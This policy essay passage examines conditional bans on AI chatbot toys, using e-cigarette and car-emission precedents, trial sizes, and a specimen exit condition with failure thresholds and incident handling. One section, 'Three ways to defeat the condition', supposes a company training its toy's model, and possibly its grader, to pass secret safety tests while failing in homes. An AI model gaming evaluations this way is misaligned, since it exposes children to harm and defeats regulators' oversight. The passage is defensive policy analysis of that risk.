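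### Millions of e-cigarettes and 39 permits

Some e-cigarettes have met the federal condition for sale. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must usually show the FDA that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh the chance that smokers will switch to the product against the chance that other people, including teenagers, will start using nicotine because of it. This lets the agency compare a vape with cigarettes, and a harmful vape can still be better than a cigarette.

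The FDA extended this rule to e-cigarettes in August 2016 but let companies keep selling products that were already on the market. After pediatricians and others sued, a court imposed a deadline for applications, eventually set for September 9, 2020. Companies sought authorization for more than 6.5 million products. The FDA authorized the first, the tobacco-flavored Vuse Solo, in October 2021, and by July 2025 it had authorized 39, all tobacco or menthol flavored.

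The approval of only 39 out of 6.5 million products exaggerates how close the condition came to a ban, because a single company accounted for about 4.5 million of them and the FDA refused to review its applications as incomplete. Large companies could get tobacco-flavored products approved, but up to July 2025 the condition had worked as a ban on fruit and candy flavors. The FDA required strong evidence that those flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavors did, by enough to outweigh their appeal to teenagers.

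Many applicants said they had learned this too late. Two makers of flavored liquids argued that the FDA had led them to believe they wouldn't need long-term studies, then rejected their applications for lacking them. A federal appeals court agreed, but in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously found that the FDA's guidance had not committed it to accepting weaker evidence. The Court sent a narrower question, about the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans, back to the appeals court. The FDA's conduct may have been lawful, but a clearer pass mark in 2019 would have spared many companies a futile application and shown others what study to run.

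Even successful applicants could wait a long time. Juul applied in July 2020. The FDA rejected its products in June 2022, withdrew the rejection two years later, and authorized them in July 2025. Meanwhile, many shops sold disposable vapes that the FDA had never authorized, which supports CCIA's warning about unregulated alternatives. Even so, the number of middle and high school students who vaped fell from about 5.4 million in 2019 to 1.6 million in 2024, according to the federal government's annual survey. The pandemic and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco may explain part of the decline.

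### Why an unmet condition may be right

Supporters of strict conditions can accept that no present product would pass and argue that none should. If every chatbot on the market sometimes encourages suicidal teenagers, the fault lies with the chatbots, and lowering the standard until one passes would defeat its purpose. A strict condition can also give companies a reason to invent something better.

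American car makers provide the best evidence for this second claim. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. No mass-produced car could do this, and the manufacturers said it was impossible in the time allowed. Regulators and Congress postponed the full standards several times, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters, and cars met the 90% targets by the early 1980s. The law set a limit that engineers could test for and that car makers could meet by changing their own product, and the car makers had an enormous market to lose.

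The e-cigarette rule did less to improve designs. Vuse Solo had been on sale since 2013, so the FDA was mostly choosing among existing products rather than prompting new ones. Silicone breast implants returned to general sale mainly because companies had collected better data rather than invented a safer implant. Conditions like these can protect people by keeping the worst products off the market, but a legislature shouldn't count on them to produce a new kind of toy.

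Companies may also respond to pressure by dropping young users. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and other harms, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18, while OpenAI and Meta added parental controls. These responses, which came before either state's 2026 law, suggest that a strict condition would lead some companies to redesign their products and others to drop young users. Companies have the most reason to drop them when adults bring in most of the revenue. A toy company can't do this because children are its market, so a condition it can meet should push it harder toward a better design.

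| Condition | Could the company meet it by changing its own product? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin mines, 1998 | Only by running a model mine elsewhere for decades | Nobody passed, and the legislature repealed it |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | No | Nobody has passed, and the ban continues |
| E-cigarettes, 2016 | Yes, with enough evidence | 39 products passed by July 2025 |
| Car emissions, 1970 | Yes | Cars met the standard, several years late |

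Four cases can't establish a general rule, but companies made progress where they controlled what the law measured. In the two cases where the evidence depended on other people's mines or a federal repository, nobody met the condition. Whether such a ban lasts seems to depend on politics. Wisconsin's ban ended without new evidence, while California's survived partly because ending it requires someone to act.

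A condition that nobody can meet would be an unreliable way to keep chatbot toys off the market for good, though it might appeal to people who want that. Companies that can't win approval with evidence can still lobby for a repeal, which would let every toy back in, including the worst. Such a condition would also let legislators avoid openly defending a permanent ban. If they think no 5-year-old should have a talking bear, however well it behaves, they should ban such toys outright.

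For legislators who would allow a chatbot toy that is safe enough, the e-cigarette and car cases favor conditions on things the maker can change, such as the rate of serious failures or how long a conversation can last. Requiring proof that the toys have no effect on children twenty years later would be closer to Wisconsin's model mine requirement, because children somewhere else would have to use the toys first.

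## Gathering evidence during a ban and lifting it in stages

A toy maker needs evidence about real children to show that it meets even an achievable condition, but a ban on sales keeps the toys away from most children. Opponents of California's ban made this one of their main arguments.

### Does a ban prevent the research it is waiting for?

Two weeks before California's ban became law, Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argued that the state would know little more in 2031 than it does now. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, concedes that researchers in the field can say very little about AI toys yet. Supporters say a ban allows time for research, but Hinduja thinks it removes the conditions researchers need. An afternoon in a laboratory can show how a child reacts to a toy, but not how a year of ordinary use affects the child's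 development.

Hinduja also objects that the ban treats careful and careless companies alike. It prohibits a toy that gives parents every transcript and deletes it after 90 days, just as it prohibits one with no parental controls. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that this removes any incentive to compete on safety. The ban also does not cover chatbots on phones and tablets. Hinduja and a colleague found that three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and that nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience.

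On attachment, Hinduja points out that children have always loved teddy bears and told them secrets. The bear now answers, and legislators can write standards for its answers. This argument is persuasive for a bear that gives bad advice, but less so for one that asks a child to stay, because a child's attachment to a silent toy doesn't depend on a company that profits from it.

Supporters reply that children should not be the test subjects. Senator Padilla said they could not be "lab rats" for technology companies (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Author of Nation's First Chatbot Protections Proposes First-In-The-Nation Moratorium on AI Chatbots*). The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay wants companies to show that toys are safe before they reach children, instead of withdrawing them "one at a time after harm is found" (letter quoted by Verghese).

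Ordinary sales have not produced much research either. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025. Yet *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, by University of Cambridge researchers, found few studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. A search of four databases returned 346 results but only seven eligible studies. All seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, before large language models became common in toys. Companies may learn a lot from their customers' conversations, but no one requires them to publish what they learn.

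Hinduja is right that a ban doesn't produce evidence by itself, but a free market doesn't either. The "lab rats" reply is a good argument against selling untested toys to everyone. It is a weaker argument against a trial in which parents know the risks and researchers can stop the study, because a child in such a trial has more protection than one whose parents bought the same toy online.

### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

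The Cambridge team's own study shows that a small amount of supervised play can reveal a lot. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project on children up to age five, focused on disadvantaged areas. The researchers surveyed early years educators and held discussions with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

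Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and ignored interruptions. When a 3-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. When a 5-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". It was also bad at pretend play. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and then changed the subject.

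Children hugged and kissed Gabbo anyway. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said this might only reflect their vivid imaginations. But she worried that children would confide in such a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. Most parents and educators still thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate.

The team recommended clearer regulation, safety labels, better privacy policies, and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, rather than a ban. It also recommended that manufacturers test toys with children and consult child protection specialists before release, and that parents keep the toys in shared rooms. The Childhood Trust, which commissioned the research, adds in *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* that suppliers of language models should give access only to companies that demonstrate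 ethical design. George Looker, who runs the charity that helped with the filming, went further and said that companies should market such toys only where a robust evidence base exists, which is close to a ban that lasts until the toys are found safe.

A study of 14 children can reveal a failure but is far too small to measure how common it is. Even if none of the 14 had reacted badly in a particular way, up to 19% of similar children might still do so. The study also couldn't show whether Gabbo affected anyone's development, because it had no comparison group or long follow-up.

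Hinduja cites the study as proof that researchers can work without a ban. They could also do the same work under a ban, since they needed a toy, some families and a children's centre, but did not need shops to sell the toy.

### Four sources of evidence

**Simulated conversations** are the easiest to continue under a ban, because a company can run the talking bear's software without making a bear. Imitating a child is the hard part. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulated children at four stages of development and compared their language with records of real children's speech. Over 1,200 conversations, leading models did up to 11.5% worse with the youngest simulated children than with standard ones, which is a good reason to test each age group separately.

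In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a language model played a child aged 7 to 11 for five turns. Human judges rated 70 of 100 sample questions clearly child-like, 26 slightly off and 4 not child-like at all. If the lapses are independent, only about one in six five-message conversations would be clearly child-like throughout.

Simulated users may also be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of real customers' messages. Children are probably even harder to imitate. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a child who had given a toy a job at a cartoon restaurant demanded a "buger" and asked whether the toy was off work. Another child repeated a false statement about a caterpillar after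 the toy had corrected it. Testers can now imitate both behaviors only because someone observed real children.

**Supervised play** lets researchers record such surprises while an adult is in the room. The sample needs variety because children's experience with AI differs widely. The participants in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) included a 9-year-old who used AI every day and an 11-year-old who didn't use it.

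**Home trials** can show what happens at bedtime, but so far they have been small or closely controlled. *ELLA* (2026) put a storytelling robot in ten children's homes for eight days, after researchers had checked every story and prepared question. That kind of check is impossible for a toy bear that generates its replies during the conversation. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) instead examined the conversations between child and robot every night. Children often gave the robot richer answers than they gave their parents, which could mean that it encouraged them to say more or that it might come to replace some family conversation.

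Nightly checks are practical in a trial. If 525 children each talk to a bear twice a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation, the team has 35 hours of reading a day. But the checks would make children in the trial safer than children who get the bear later. Having staff watch over Therabot's users created the same problem. Researchers would therefore have to record every time they stepped in.

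**Places where sales continue** offer researchers more families to study. In Britain, 52 members of Parliament asked the government in November to stop sales of AI toys until they are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Campaigners said that a bunny that had given sexualized answers was off sale for only about 48 hours. Researchers could follow British families who own these toys, and also families in California, where the ban starts in January 2027, and New York, where it starts too late for this holiday season (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Neither law stops families from keeping toys they already own.

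However, families who buy a talking toy differ from those who don't. If parents are more likely to buy one for a lonely child, loneliness among owners doesn't show that the toy caused it. It is also somewhat uncomfortable for a state to protect its own children from an experiment while waiting for results from children elsewhere.

### Making room for research

The California and New York bans forbid manufacturing the toys as well as selling them, and neither contains an exemption for research. A company in California therefore can't build toys for a trial, even if it gives them away. A university there could perhaps lend families toys made elsewhere, because the text that GovBuddy reproduces doesn't mention lending. Lending would be riskier in New York, whose ban also forbids distribution, according to the State Assembly print.

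California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for certain business purposes, including work related to "internal research". A company might argue that this covers a prototype in its laboratory, but it would struggle to argue that it covers a year of testing in 525 family homes.

Medical device law already has a way to gather this evidence, the **investigational device exemption**, which lets a company supply an unapproved device for a study. Under the eCFR's *FDA action on applications*, the study can normally start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. A rejected applicant can respond or request a hearing, according to the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*. For lower-risk devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 812* requires approval from an ethics committee but usually no application to the agency. A study of a banned device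 needs the FDA's express approval, so it can't start automatically after 30 days or with only an ethics committee's approval. A chatbot toy under a moratorium is also a banned product, so a toy law should require express approval too.

Regulatory sandboxes are a looser arrangement, in which a regulator supervises a company's trial of a new product and relaxes some rules during the trial. Texas lets approved companies test AI systems this way for up to 36 months if they report every quarter. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows its agreed plan in good faith avoids fines but still has to pay for damage it causes. Sandboxes are a good way to get a product into use under supervision, but they don't generally require a comparison group or a minimum number of users. A toy company could therefore finish a trial with thousands of happy customers and still not know whether its product causes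 dependence.

Federal rules on research with children give them more protection. An ethics committee has to approve the study, parents have to give permission, and children who are old enough have to agree. If the risk is greater than that of daily life or a routine check-up, the study usually has to offer the child some prospect of direct benefit. A committee might decide that a closely supervised bear poses no more than everyday risk, especially after millions of good simulated conversations. Otherwise, researchers would have to argue that the bear could help the children, perhaps with language.

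These rules mainly cover research that the federal health department conducts or funds, and similar rules cover studies the FDA regulates, so a toy company that pays for its own trial might not be covered. A research exemption in a toy ban should therefore require every trial to undergo the same ethics review and to get the express permission that device law requires for banned products.

### How many children a trial needs

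Suppose researchers give one group of children the talking bear and another an ordinary teddy bear, and after a year measure their development with a standard test. They want to rule out that the talking bear is worse by more than a margin of δ standard deviations. The number of children needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 21 / δ²

The 1.96 limits a bear whose harm exactly equals the margin to a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.28 gives a bear that makes no difference a 90% chance.

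| Largest harm the trial rules out | On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points | Children per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 3 points | About 525 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1.5 points | About 2,100 |

A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Many parents would mind that, but halving the margin would require four times as many children. If a fifth of the families drop out, the smaller trial would have to recruit about 1,310 children to finish with 1,050.

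That would be a very large study for this field. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development* combines 66 studies with a total of 3,468 participants, an average of about 53 per study. The average benefit was about 0.32 standard deviations, but the results varied too much to assume that a particular toy would help. Long studies of families are possible. In *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*, staff visited some homes every two weeks for 18 months, although the trial's chatbot advised caregivers and did not talk with children.

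The bear's trial would take three years: six months to prepare, a year to recruit, a year of use and six months of analysis. Researchers could finish before California's ban expires if they started by the end of 2027.

The trial could still miss harm concentrated in a few children. Suppose the bear sets 5% of children back by a full standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average loss is 0.05 standard deviations, so the bear would pass about two times in three, although it would seriously affect 5,000 of the 100,000 children who later got one. The trial would also miss many rare harms. If none of the 525 children with a bear suffered a particular injury, it could still happen to about 570 in 100,000. The trial also couldn't show effects that appear only in adolescence, or effects on families too busy or too troubled to volunteer.

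The recordings might be as useful as the test scores. In a year, 525 children would have about 383,000 conversations with the bear, including perhaps 190 in which a child was in serious distress. Testers could finally check whether their simulated conversations resemble real ones.

### A specimen exit condition for the talking bear

Padilla said at the outset that "reasonable guardrails around what is permitted to go to market" were possible, as Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026) reported. The condition below illustrates what those guardrails could look like. No legislature has proposed it, and one that did might choose quite different numbers.

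It would replace the end date in the law and lift the ban for one product at a time. Before any sale, the company would have to meet these thresholds:

| Hazard | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Harmful content and missed distress, overall | Fewer than one serious failure per million conversations, with 95% confidence |
| Missed distress, tested separately | No serious failure in 30,000 conversations with a distressed child |
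| Emotional dependence and displaced play | After a year, no harm above 0.2 standard deviations on agreed measures of dependence, play and social development |
| Data exposure | A clean outside security audit, and deletion of routine recordings after 30 days |

The rest of the condition covers procedure:

1. **Research permit.** The company may make bears for an approved trial and lend them to families, free of charge.
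2. **Evidence.** A laboratory that the company doesn't choose runs the conversation tests, using new and secret conversations. The company pays the cost and submits a short safety case that opens with the worst unresolved hazard.
3. **Decider.** A state board, with members who know child development, statistics and software and have no stake in any toy company, decides whether the evidence meets the thresholds. The legislature sets the thresholds.
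4. **Deadline.** The board has 30 days to say whether an application is complete, and then 180 days to decide.
5. **Default.** If the board misses the deadline, the bear stays off sale and the decision passes to a standing panel of outside experts, who have 90 days.
6. **Limited release.** The company may sell 10,000 bears to families who agree to monitoring. Full release follows after a year with no more than one detected serious failure.
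7. **Incident reporting.** The company reports each serious failure within 72 hours, and the board publishes monthly totals.
8. **Withdrawal.** Permission ends if the company hides an incident, changes the model without approval, or loses track of more than a fifth of the trial's children during a five-year follow-up. It also ends if failures exceed the threshold.

The limit of one detected failure comes from the earlier arithmetic. The 10,000 bears would have 7.3 million conversations in a year. If the automatic grader catches 80% of serious failures, this is equivalent to checking about 5.8 million conversations perfectly, which is enough to support the one-in-a-million bound with one detected failure but not with two. A bear whose failure rate is exactly at that bound would have about a 2% chance of passing, while one ten times safer would have about an 88% chance.

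The reporting deadline has to be short because a trick can use up a bear's yearly allowance of failures in a week. California will require companion chatbot operators to report to its Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An annual report would come too late to stop such a trick.

### The first serious failure after release

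Suppose that in the fourth month of the limited release, a girl tells the bear that her uncle hits her, and the bear responds with a joke. The grader flags the conversation and a reviewer confirms the failure. The first priority is to protect the girl. A child protection worker should decide whom to contact, because an automatic message to her parents could reach someone involved in the abuse.

The company reports the failure and preserves the recording and the exact version of the software. The laboratory then replays the conversation 1,000 times with varied wording. If the bear answers badly once or twice, the girl was probably very unlucky, and the release can continue. If it answers badly 300 times, every child who says something similar is at risk, and the board orders the company to switch all its bears to a scripted response to distress until a repaired version passes the tests.

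The board wouldn't withdraw the bear after one failure, because even a bear ten times safer than the threshold has about a 44% chance of at least one detected failure during the limited release. A second detected failure would stop new sales and block full release. A bear that safe would still have about a 12% chance of being stopped this way. That is harsh on the company, but a more lenient rule would shift the risk from the company to children while the bear's safety is still uncertain.

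After full release, the threshold permits up to 73 serious failures a year, so the board would need to consider their timing as well as their total. It could suspend the bears' conversations whenever the grader detects five serious failures in a week. Bears failing at exactly the threshold rate would trigger this about once every three years, while a viral trick for making bears misbehave could trigger it within a day. Sales would end if the yearly total, corrected for failures the grader misses, passed 73.

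### A new version of the model

The company's supplier will eventually replace the language model. Under a change control plan like the one sketched earlier for the bear, the board could agree in advance to accept any new version that passes a fresh round of both conversation tests. The new version would then go to 10,000 bears for a month before going to the rest. Those bears would have about 600,000 conversations, enough for the grader to almost certainly catch at least one failure if the new version failed in ten of every million conversations.

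Nobody can repeat a year-long trial every time a model changes, so dependence is harder to recheck. The board could compare children's behavior with the new version to their behavior in the trial. If children tried to restart the bear after its ten minutes were up, or talked about it as a friend, much more often than in the trial, the company would need a new trial. This is a stopgap, since no study has shown that such signs predict harm. It would be safer for the company to keep the same model for several years, even if it came to seem old-fashioned.

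The company can't run millions of test conversations before making an emergency repair. The board could allow an immediate change if it only blocks replies. The company would then have to rerun the distress tests within two weeks, because a stricter filter may also block a kind answer to a frightened child. If the supplier changed the model without warning, the bear would switch to scripted lines.

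### Three ways to defeat the condition

A company could train its bear to pass the test. Keeping the test conversations secret makes this harder, but a company that has been tested before could guess the kinds of questions. Suppose its bear passes and then fails ten times per million conversations in real homes. In the limited release, the second detected failure would come after about two weeks on average, and the board would stop sales. The laboratory would have to run the grader during the release too, since a company that trains its bear to pass the test could also train its own grader to pass the bear. The limited release is a second chance to catch such a bear, but some children would have had a bad conversation before sales stopped.

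Testing would be expensive for a small company. At the invented prices used earlier, a company that sells 5,000 bears would pay about $310 per bear for the trial and the main conversation test. It would also need two years of limited release to collect as many conversations as a company with 10,000 bears.

Small companies could share a trial, but each would still have to test its own filters. A state could also pay for a trial and publish the results. A company that can't afford a shared trial or its own filter tests could sell a scripted toy, which would need much less testing for harmful content. Some small companies would still give up, and a legislature that adopts this condition should admit that.

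A regulator that never decides is the hardest case. The board might have too few staff, or its members might fear bad press if a bear they approved harmed a child. The outside panel helps, particularly if applicants' fees pay for it, and a company could ask a court to order a decision. The board would also have to publish which threshold a rejected bear missed and by how much, so that a court could tell whether the refusal was based on evidence or was an excuse.

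If the panel also failed to decide, the bear would stay off sale. Treating silence as approval works tolerably for device studies because those studies expose only a limited number of patients, under an ethics committee's supervision. Here it would put an unexamined toy in shops. Silence could reasonably extend a research permit, so that a trial already under way didn't have to stop, but it shouldn't authorize sales.

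The ban could still last for decades, as California's nuclear moratorium has. To guard against this, the legislature could require itself to vote on whether to keep the condition, change it or ban the toys outright if no toy has been approved after five years. It couldn't force a future legislature to hold that vote, but the board could publish annual counts of applications, refusals and missed deadlines, which would make it harder to pretend that the condition was working.
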